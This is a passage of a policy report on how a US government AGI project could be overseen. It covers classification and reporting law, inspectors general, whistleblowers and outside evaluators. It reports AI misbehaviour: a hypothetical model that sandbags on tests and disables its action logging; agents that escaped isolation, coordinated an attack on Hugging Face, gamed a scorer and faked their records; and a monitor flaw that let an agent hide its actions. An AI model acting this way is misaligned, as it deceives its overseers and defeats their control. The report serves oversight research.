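Clayton argues that candid talks keep the government informed without holding developers back. Kupor adds that an American slowdown would not stop other countries, and says in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that there is "no magical kill switch". The accord's supporters think voluntary rules can adapt faster than a statute. They have a point, because six companies accepted audit dates within about two months, while Congress had not passed a general law on testing. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law later.

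Critics reply that the public wants binding rules and that a government gives up its responsibility when it lets companies police themselves. They cite polls showing strong support in both parties for mandatory federal oversight, according to HotHardware's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. Crowell & Moring note that President Biden had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in 2023, when models were much less powerful, and that Illinois now requires safety audits by law.

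The incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. Anthropic told the government about the visa applications though no law required it to. OpenAI's agents got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission that summer, and Görgen writes that the company did not notice. A legal duty to report would have helped little until someone noticed, and an auditor who tested the company's detection methods might have helped more. But under the accord the company could keep an embarrassing finding quiet. This is the voluntary approach's greatest weakness, and the critics seem right that at least the duty to report should be law.

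Kupor accepts part of the criticism. He told CNBC that the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force* reports that he wants the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission to apply existing law. Legal experts doubt that this will be easy, because lawmakers did not have AI models in mind when they wrote the laws on product liability and hacking.

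Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows the model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. That organisation can fine or expel its members, and expulsion is a serious penalty because the law requires most brokers to belong. An AI version would be much weaker without a similar law, since a company could respond to a fine by leaving.

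The Force will probably deliver its recommendations to a less friendly Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues describe plans to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, though party leaders disagree about whether a select panel on AI should take part. One business group wants the government to be able to halt deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Neither the accord nor the Force gives the government that power.

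Even a stronger version of the present system would be hard to apply to a national AGI project. The accord relies on company boards, which a federal laboratory would not have, and Kupor's enforcement plan relies on agencies that supervise private business. If the government built AGI, the officials who now demand incident reports from companies would have to demand them from colleagues who answer to the same president.

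## What US law would supply where a proposal is silent

The US-China Commission asked Congress for an AGI programme without naming anyone to check its safety, and most other plans also leave much of the oversight to existing law. A government project would be subject from the start to decades of statutes on secrecy, spending and complaints. Congress wrote these mainly to prevent leaks, waste and illegal conduct, and they don't require anyone to test an AI model for deception or loss of control. But they largely determine who outside the project would learn of a failed test. The statutes described here were in force in 2025. Congress amends several of them almost every year in the defence authorisation act, so details such as deadlines may have changed.

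### Who can make a test result secret

The president sets the basic rules on classification. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the president, the vice president, certain agency heads and officials they delegate this power to can classify information for the first time. They must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. The information must also belong to a listed subject, such as weapons, intelligence, or science and technology related to national security, and AI test results would easily fit. The order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. It therefore doesn't normally cover OpenAI's private test results, but it would if OpenAI produced them under a project contract.

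An official usually makes these decisions in bulk, by writing a classification guide. If one line of the guide classifies the results of loss-of-control tests as Top Secret, every engineer who later writes up such a test must mark the report Top Secret.

Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. This would help against a simple cover-up, but a failed test would usually also give officials a legitimate reason for secrecy. The same report might show that a manager ignored a warning and reveal a weakness that a Chinese hacker could exploit. Because the ban depends on the official's purpose, a critic would have to show that the report was classified to protect the manager's reputation rather than to keep the weakness from hackers.

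*EO 13526* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets someone with access to the report challenge its classification and appeal to an interagency panel, and it prohibits retaliation. It also requires officials who classify information to take annual training that covers how to avoid over-classification. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, required inspectors general to evaluate their agencies' classification practices, but only until 2016.

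These protections last only as long as the order does, and any president can replace it without asking Congress. *Exemption 1*, a guide by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press to part of the public-records law, listed it as the governing order in early 2025.

### Information that is secret from creation

Nuclear weapons information follows a stricter rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and similar materials, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. No official has to classify such data. The government interprets the Act to mean that the data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if the creator is a private citizen who has never seen a government document.

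In 1979 the government used the Act to get a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The author had worked largely from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

The definition of Restricted Data doesn't cover AI, so most AGI research would fall outside it, but parts of a safety evaluation could fall inside. If a tester asks a model to design an atomic bomb and the answer is correct, the transcript may be Restricted Data, and the tester may need a clearance to keep the transcript or even to find out that the answer is correct. This is partly why Anthropic had the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons,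 test its models for nuclear knowledge. If a national laboratory trained a model on weapons data, the government could argue that the model's weights were Restricted Data, although no court seems to have considered the question.

Congress could extend the rule to AI, but that would reach much further than classifying a project's own files. A professor who independently discovered a dangerous training method, or a way to detect deception in a model, might commit a crime by publishing it.

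### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Under the 2009 order, normally only the heads of a few departments and the director of national intelligence can create a special access programme. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary access rules are insufficient. An AGI project that several foreign intelligence services were trying to penetrate would probably qualify.

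Section 119 of title 10 of the US Code sets the reporting rules for the Pentagon's programmes. The defence secretary must notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and wait 30 days before starting a programme. By 1 March each year the secretary must send the committees a report with a short description of each programme, its main milestones, and its past and expected costs. The secretary can leave out information if including it would harm national security. That information then goes only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, about eight people in total. Pentagon staff call programmes handled this way "waived" programmes.

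A programme director could meet these requirements without mentioning a safety test. The 30-day wait is more useful, because the committees could ask for independent testing before the first training run and threaten to withhold money if the Pentagon refused.

The intelligence committees have a broader right to information, but only about intelligence activities. The National Security Act of 1947 requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of these activities, including significant failures. Developing AGI isn't an intelligence activity in itself, so the committees would have no clear right to the safety record of a model that the Pentagon built for general use. They would be entitled to hear about the NSA's own work for the project, or about a model that the CIA used for spying.

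If the project supported covert action abroad, as the Harris brothers suggest it might, the president could in extraordinary circumstances limit the first notice of that action to eight congressional leaders. Most of them would not be among the eight members who would know about a waived programme, so hardly anyone in Congress might know both how a model had failed its tests and what operations it was supporting.

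### Auditors and inspectors

The Government Accountability Office can evaluate almost any federal programme, usually at a congressional committee's request, and it has cleared staff who have reviewed secret weapons programmes. Its head can sue an agency that withholds records, except records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The offensive counterintelligence team that the Harrises want inside the project might fall under that exception, and a president could try to stretch the exception to cover records of the team's work with the AI models.

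A department's inspector general investigates it from inside but reports to Congress as well as to the department's head. The Inspector General Act normally bars the head from stopping an audit, but the defence secretary can prohibit one that requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence matters or other information whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary then has 30 days to give Congress the reasons.

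The attorney general and the secretaries of the treasury and homeland security have similar powers, but the energy secretary does not. In this respect, a project would be easier to audit under the Energy Department, which the Harrises consider the most likely supervisor, than under the Pentagon.

A president can also dismiss an inspector general, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, without meeting either requirement. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

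The Pentagon has another official whose work comes closer to technical safety review. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983, judges whether the armed forces have tested major weapons adequately and whether the weapons work. The director reports to Congress each year, and a major weapon normally can't go into full production until the director has reported on it. That gives the director some influence over timing, but only late in a programme. An AI model may be dangerous earlier, during training, and it has no production stage at which such a rule would apply. The office also lost capacity in May 2025, when Defence Secretary Hegseth cut its staff by about half, to 46 people.

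### Records requests and whistleblowers

The first exemption in the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold information that is "properly classified" under an executive order. A report that an official classified to hide a mistake is not properly classified, so a journalist can argue for its release. A judge can read the report in private and order the agency to release it. However, judges usually defer to officials on national security, and the journalist has to argue without having seen the report. An agency can sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists. A separate exemption protects companies' trade secrets, so declassifying a test report might not be enough to make it public.

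The legal protection for an engineer who raises concerns depends on the employer. A civilian employee of the Defense Department can take classified concerns to the inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel (which investigates retaliation against federal staff) and, in many cases, Congress. Staff at the NSA and other intelligence agencies have a separate procedure under a 1998 law. They can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

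Most researchers in a project like the Commission's would probably work for contractors. Section 4701 of title 10 forbids defence contractors from punishing employees for taking certain concerns to an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, a member of Congress or a responsible manager. The section generally doesn't cover contractors' work for the intelligence agencies, and it doesn't entitle anyone to give classified information to someone who isn't authorized to receive it.

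Protection also depends on the type of concern. For safety problems that don't involve lawbreaking or mismanagement, the statutes protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, wording that *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that Congress relax. If a model tried to deceive its operators in one test out of 500, an engineer might reasonably be alarmed but would struggle to say whom the behavior endangered, how or when.

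A manager could also end an employee's work on the project by getting the employee's clearance suspended. Federal law prohibits doing this in retaliation for a lawful report. But courts generally do not review the merits of clearance decisions, so the employee has to appeal within the executive branch. The employee cannot do the job in the meantime.

### A failed test in a secret project

Suppose Congress enacts the Commission's wording unchanged, and the Pentagon hires a developer and runs the project as a waived special access programme. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

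In April, the developer's engineers test a new model on a copy of the project's network. The model hides its hacking ability whenever it recognises a test, and on one occasion it switches off the software that records its actions. It has failed under the developer's own rules. The table shows who would find out if neither the contract nor the statute added any reporting duties.

| Who | How they would find out | Could they halt the work? | Could they judge the result? |
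|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's engineers and managers | They ran the test | They could pause it, but the Pentagon could demand that they resume or hire another company | Yes |
| The Pentagon's programme office and the defence secretary | From the developer, if it chose to tell them | Yes | Partly, with the department's AI specialists |
| The president | From the defence secretary, or not at all | Yes | Only through advisers |
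| About eight committee leaders | From a briefing, or possibly the annual report due the next March | No, though Congress could cut the money or change the law | Rarely |
| The intelligence committees | Only if an intelligence agency were involved | No, with the same exception | Rarely |
| The inspector general | From a complaint or an audit | No | Few staff could |
| The Government Accountability Office | From an audit that a committee requested | No | Some staff could |
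| NIST's testing centre, METR and other outside testers | Only if the Pentagon invited them | No | Yes |
| The public | From a leak or a later declassification | No | Some independent researchers could |

Only the president and officials who answer to the president could order a lasting halt, and the law would not require the developer's engineers to tell any of them about the test. Pentagon contracts often include a clause that lets the government stop work immediately, but the officials who could use it would also be responsible for winning the race to AGI.

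An engineer who thought her managers were playing down the result could complain to the inspector general, who would need investigators with access to the programme. The secretary could prohibit the investigation. If she wrote to her own senator, who was not among the eight members of Congress with access, she could be revealing secrets. Members of Congress don't go through the usual clearance process, but the executive branch largely controls which of them learn about a waived programme.

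The eight leaders might hear nothing for 11 months, and the developer could have trained a successor by then. If they objected, they would have to persuade other members to cut the programme's funds without saying why. The multiyear contracts the Commission recommended would also make cancellation expensive.

Members of Congress would have little technical help of their own. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, whose scientists advised members. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) calls for rebuilding it. The Government Accountability Office has taken over some of this work, but it would need access to the programme before it could advise on the test.

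When Axios asked Kuiken whether people could lose control of AGI, he acknowledged that there were "definitely risks along the way" and said the country would have to confront them. Existing law would not require the Pentagon to do so. Congress could close much of the gap by adding a short requirement to the Commission's text that the developer report any failed safety test to the secretary and named committees within a few days, though the committees would still need someone to explain what the result meant.

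### A standing reviewer for secret facilities

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, on which Hastings-Woodhouse modeled her own board, shows how outsiders can review secret work continuously. Congress created it in 1988 in response to problems that secrecy had allowed at nuclear weapons plants. According to AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, the plants had operated for about 40 years with little outside checking of their compliance with environmental and health laws. In the 1980s, journalists reported contaminated soil and water and violations of workers' safety. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) blames the government, which had kept independent reviewers away in order to produce as many weapons as possible. An AGI project in a race with China would also be secret and under pressure to produce.

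The Board is an executive branch agency outside the Energy Department, with its own budget. Its engineers, who hold security clearances, examine the designs and safety analyses of the department's nuclear weapons facilities, and some of them work permanently at the main sites. The Board publishes their regular reports without classified details. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the energy secretary a formal recommendation, which the secretary must normally accept or reject within 45 days. A secretary who persists in rejecting a recommendation must explain why to Congress. If the danger is imminent or severe, the Board can take its recommendation to the president.

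The Board has no veto and can't fine anyone or close a plant. Even so, AllGov's undated profile states that the department had never formally rejected one of its recommendations. The department's duty to answer in public seems to have given the Board considerable influence for a long time.

By late 2026, empty seats and the Energy Department's refusals had weakened the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's influence. According to Neugeboren, the Board also could not get operational databases or unredacted reports by senior officials. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a post on the campaigning website nuclear-news, says the Board could no longer issue formal recommendations because it lacked a quorum. It also complains that the department had restricted the Board's inspectors at Los Alamos while the laboratory was increasing its production of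 plutonium cores for warheads.

The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, suspects that "Project Velocity", the department's new programme, is meant to weaken safety rules to speed up weapons production, though the department would presumably describe it differently. Either way, the department's refusals came during a push to build more weapons, when outside review was especially valuable.

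The law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the Board's work, so the Board reviews the places that make, store and take apart warheads. An AI board with the same limits could inspect a data centre's power supply and locks but not the model running inside it. Its remit would therefore have to cover the model's behaviour, and its staff would need the weights, the training records and their own computers to test the model.

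The process would also have to be faster. Forty-five days is a reasonable time to answer a concern about an old building, but a large part of a training run could happen in that time. Congress could instead require the project to answer the board before starting its next stage of training. This would be weaker than the veto Hastings-Woodhouse wants, but it would prevent the project from moving to the next stage while the board waited for an answer.

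The statute should explicitly grant the board access to special access programmes, because a secretary who can decide case by case can also refuse. Members could stay in office until the Senate confirmed their successors, which would keep the board from emptying if replacements were neglected, though not if members were dismissed. The board would need permission to pay far more than ordinary civil service salaries, since the AI companies would want to hire the same people. It could publish how many serious test failures it had reviewed and how many of its recommendations the project had rejected. The public could learn something about the project's safety from those figures, but a spy could not use them to learn how any of its models worked.

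### Proposals for a committee on AI

In the autumn of 2026 several members of Congress proposed a new committee on AI. On 9 September Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a Senate select committee, meaning one set up for a particular subject, and Senator Ben Ray Luján made a similar request on 24 September. According to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026), Luján argued that AI was advancing faster than the existing committees and their technical staff could consistently evaluate it. He wanted a select committee to hold hearings, develop policy and coordinate the existing committees' work without replacing them, but did not specify its members or exact jurisdiction.

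The idea gained support after Democrats won both chambers in November. Senator John Hickenlooper pressed the two candidates for Democratic leader to create a select committee, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, an Associated Press report. His priorities included strong requirements for third-party evaluation of AI. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, replied that Congress needed a joint committee, with members from both chambers. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also supports a joint committee, mainly because of the danger from AI systems that automate AI research.

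Congress has a precedent in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which from 1946 to 1977 supervised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the nuclear programme. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the committee as an 18-member panel with control over all legislation on nuclear power and weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed" of all its activities, and the committee could see secret data that no other committee could. In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks suggested the joint committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

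In the example of the failed test, members of a committee with those rights could insist on hearing about the result in April, and its permanent, cleared staff could include people able to understand it. A joint committee would also be a single place to take a secret complaint, whichever agency ran the project.

But the atomic energy committee helped expand the programme it was supposed to oversee. Its admirers credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from a hostile Navy, and with most of the civilian nuclear power programme. Few other members of Congress could challenge its judgement because other committees couldn't see the same data, and by the 1970s critics regarded it as too close to the nuclear industry. An AI committee whose members wanted to beat China could develop in the same way. The Congressional Research Service also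 attributes the committee's power to personalities and circumstances, so copying its legal powers might not reproduce its influence.

Other objections are more practical. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", though he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* notes that earlier AI working groups and committees produced little more than basic proposals and road maps. A new panel could also delay bills that existing committees are ready to consider. Committee leaders have an obvious interest in making these arguments because they would lose influence, but Luján's version would not take any subject away from them.

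Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, prefers a bipartisan commission with members from government and the private sector. She cites the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. She also wants Congress to require independent reviewers inside the companies without waiting for the commission's report. A commission could recommend how to supervise a national AGI project, but commissions usually disband after they report, and the project would need supervision for years.

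No committee existed at the start of December. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer over Van Hollen on 1 December, and Lau and colleagues found that Schumer had taken no position on a joint committee. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, had not ruled out a select panel in the House, but in November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of serious AI incidents and advise Congress how to respond. But a caucus is an informal group that can't issue subpoenas or demand access to a secret programme.

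## Could an outside evaluator work under these security rules?

Most plans for a national AGI project contain much more detail on keeping spies out than on letting reviewers in. "Silent" in the table means that the plan gives no answer, which leaves the choice to whoever runs the project.

| Proposal or programme | Who sees the system and the evidence? | What clearance do they need? | Independent of management? | Can they stop work? | To whom do they report? | What can the public read? |
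|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission, 2024 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Aschenbrenner | Vetted staff; NSA testers for security | Clearance and extreme vetting | No independent reviewer | Only the chain of command | The chain of command | Silent |
| Harris brothers | Staff and overseers; auditors in an undefined role | Intensive vetting; special permits for foreigners | Partly: officials supervise companies | Grounds for a halt, but nobody named to order it | Project leaders and security officials | "As much transparency" as possible, with no documents named |
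| Hastings-Woodhouse | Board, audit team and risk team | Strict, but lighter for treaty research | The board is; the teams belong to the project | Yes | The board and a senior official | An inspector general's report without secrets |
| Ackerman | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Schneier and Sanders | Open models; no evaluator named | Silent | Silent | Government limits on training | Congress | Open models |
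| Genesis Mission | Vetted partners; nobody has to evaluate models | Depends on the material | Silent | Silent | The president, yearly, with no duty to cover safety | No duty to publish |
| White House accord | An auditor of the company's controls | Silent | Partly: the company hires the auditor | No | A committee of the company's board | No duty to publish |
| Voluntary federal testing | Government testers, if the developer agrees | Clearance for the NSA's process | Yes, of the developer | No | Their agencies | Very little |

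Only the accord commits anyone to admitting an external evaluator, and it covers private laboratories that a national project might replace. Hastings-Woodhouse gives reviewers by far the most power, but those reviewers would work for the project or approve its decisions, so nobody outside the project would check them.

Outside evaluators would be easier to add to some proposals than to others. The Commission attached no security rules to its programme, so Congress or a contracting officer could give evaluators access by adding a paragraph. Aschenbrenner wants to limit knowledge of the key methods to a few dozen people, and an evaluator would have to become one of them. Genesis already admits outsiders as research partners, so it would mainly need to assign some of them to test models.

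### What an evaluator needs

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), distinguished three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model questions and read the answers. White-box access adds the weights and internal computations. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and tested the model. Jacob Charnock and colleagues added time as a separate matter in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). A thorough evaluation could call for all of the following:

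- Queries to the model, in large numbers, since a tester who asks badly can miss a dangerous ability.
- A version without safeguards. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may still know how.
- Internal records, such as training logs, incident reports and the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including this reasoning.
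- The weights or internal computations, which an evaluator can work with on the developer's computers without taking a copy.
- Private interviews with staff, who know which tests went wrong and which records are missing.
- Time to follow up. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how federal testers found two flaws in an OpenAI agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker. After more analysis they combined the flaws with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time.
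- Freedom to report the findings, including what the evaluator could not check.

Even an evaluator with all of this could not certify that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit safety group, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents. These limits are a reason to give evaluators records of how a model behaves in real use as well as its test scores.

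### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many found a way to leave messages on an internal server, and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

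*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation that OpenAI let outsiders conduct. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and were in its offices that evening. They spent six days there over three visits.

OpenAI gave the evaluators more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The evaluators also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the analysis, and OpenAI switched off the model's cyber safeguards when these interfered with the work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of the model, worth about $400,000.

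The return visits made the evidence much better. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it provided an overlapping set of 1,196, found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An evaluator who receives one batch of records and can't go back for more can't check its completeness this way.

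About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had used the board took part in the attack. Many had started with exercises that nobody could solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some also experimented with falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small faked entries.

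In the August investigation, the investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, so the investigation fell short of METR's own standard.

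The three people also had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. They saw no case of it lying about the evidence but were not confident they would have noticed.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

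A commenter on the copy posted on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes and doesn't need an airline's consent. That is a fair standard for a government project too. Still, METR's terms allowed a detailed public account of a very embarrassing failure.

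### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners regulators station in large banks but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners.

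In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

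Anthropic is developing two lower tiers that give evaluators less access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, is in that tier.

Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, has a clearer conflict of interest. Anthropic is funding its work, and the two companies have shared a business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

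OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study one very large training run, which is less than it proposed. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

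Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

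OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards exist yet. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but thinks it doesn't meet Altman's promise. He seems right, since none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Anthropic has come much closer to its promise, but so far it has only one evaluator, and nobody outside the company enforces the terms.

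Staff must also feel able to speak to the evaluator. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC, in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid the company would search their phones. In a classified project, an employee who misjudged what they could tell an evaluator might be prosecuted as well as dismissed, so the rules would have to state plainly that staff may answer a cleared evaluator's questions.

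### RAND's five security levels

The security that the Harris brothers want for their project is the highest level of a scale that RAND published in 2024. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined each level by the attacker it should stop:

1. an amateur with several days and up to $1,000;
2. a capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000;
3. a criminal group of about ten experts with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider;
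4. a standard operation by a leading state's hackers, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million;
5. a state's top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

RAND expected that a company would need the government's help to reach level five, the top security level. Since 2025, a group of specialists called the SL5 Task Force has been working out what that level would require in practice, so that developers can prepare early.

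The scale measures only how well a developer protects the weights from theft, but each higher level also tightens the limits on who and what can reach them, including evaluators. At the middle levels, an outside evaluator can work through a well-guarded remote connection. At the top level, the network that holds the weights would have almost no link to the outside, so an evaluator would probably have to go to the machine.

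Limiting how much data can leave a facility interferes with evaluation less than most security measures, because a model's weights take up far more space than a report about it. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the facility lets out only 10 megabytes a day. An evaluator could send out thousands of pages of text daily, but a thief would need almost 550 years to move the weights. Anthropic introduced early limits on outgoing data in 2025. Such limits don't protect the research ideas that worry Aschenbrenner, since a single page can describe a training method.

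### Which rules stop which tests

An air gap prevents remote testing. Evaluators also can't use their own software and AI tools until project staff have inspected them and brought them in. Agents that need the internet for a task must use a simulated version. But evaluators who travel to the site can still query the model, read records and interview staff. The project might be more willing to let evaluators study the weights, because they couldn't send a copy out over a network.

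METR and Redwood have already tried something similar. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that each organization sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI had the researchers escorted on site and kept their company-issued devices on the premises. They still found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI's building was not air-gapped, but most of these arrangements would also work in one that was. The evaluators would also need plenty of computing power inside the building.

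Clearances mostly cause delay, though in an emergency a delay can amount to a refusal. A Top Secret clearance often takes many months, whereas METR's investigators started work on the day they reached an agreement. The project could solve this by having a pool of evaluators cleared in advance. Another department or Congress should arrange sponsorship for the clearances, because a project that sponsored its own reviewers could drop an inconvenient one.

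Citizenship rules don't restrict the kinds of tests that can be run, but they could exclude many experts, since so many of the leading companies' researchers come from abroad. Special permits could let some foreign specialists do less sensitive work, and others could design tests for cleared staff to run.

Such tests suit questions with fixed answers, such as whether a model can explain each step of making a weapon. To stop the project from training the model on the questions, the designer could keep them sealed until the day of the test, and a cleared observer could watch. The method is much worse at detecting strange behaviour. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30–40% of its exercises were impossible to solve as intended, and this helped drive OpenAI's agents to cheat. A designer who received only the scores would have little chance of discovering that.

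Need-to-know rules hinder investigations most. An official can easily approve a fixed list of questions for a model, but an investigator doesn't know at the start which records will matter. METR had to ask for more data after seeing the first batch, and in a secret project each new request could need a new approval. Anthropic's arrangement suggests a better rule, which is to let an evaluator see everything except a few categories named in advance. Congress could write that rule into the project's statute and let someone outside the project settle disputes.

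Publication review can keep a test result from everyone who might act on it, though it does not prevent the test itself. The usual compromise is a full secret report with a short public summary. After the monitoring review, OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad outline, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. METR's terms at Anthropic are better because METR can tell readers when it disagrees with a redaction. A national project could give its evaluator the same right and set officials a deadline, after which the evaluator could publish a prepared statement on whether the model had passed.

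Evaluators might also hesitate to accept the government's conditions. People who receive the most closely held intelligence normally agree to lifelong official review of their writing on related subjects. A METR researcher who spent a month inside the project might therefore need permission years later to publish work on a private company's model. An agreement limited to the project's own secrets would make recruitment easier.

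### Would the plans have allowed METR's investigation?

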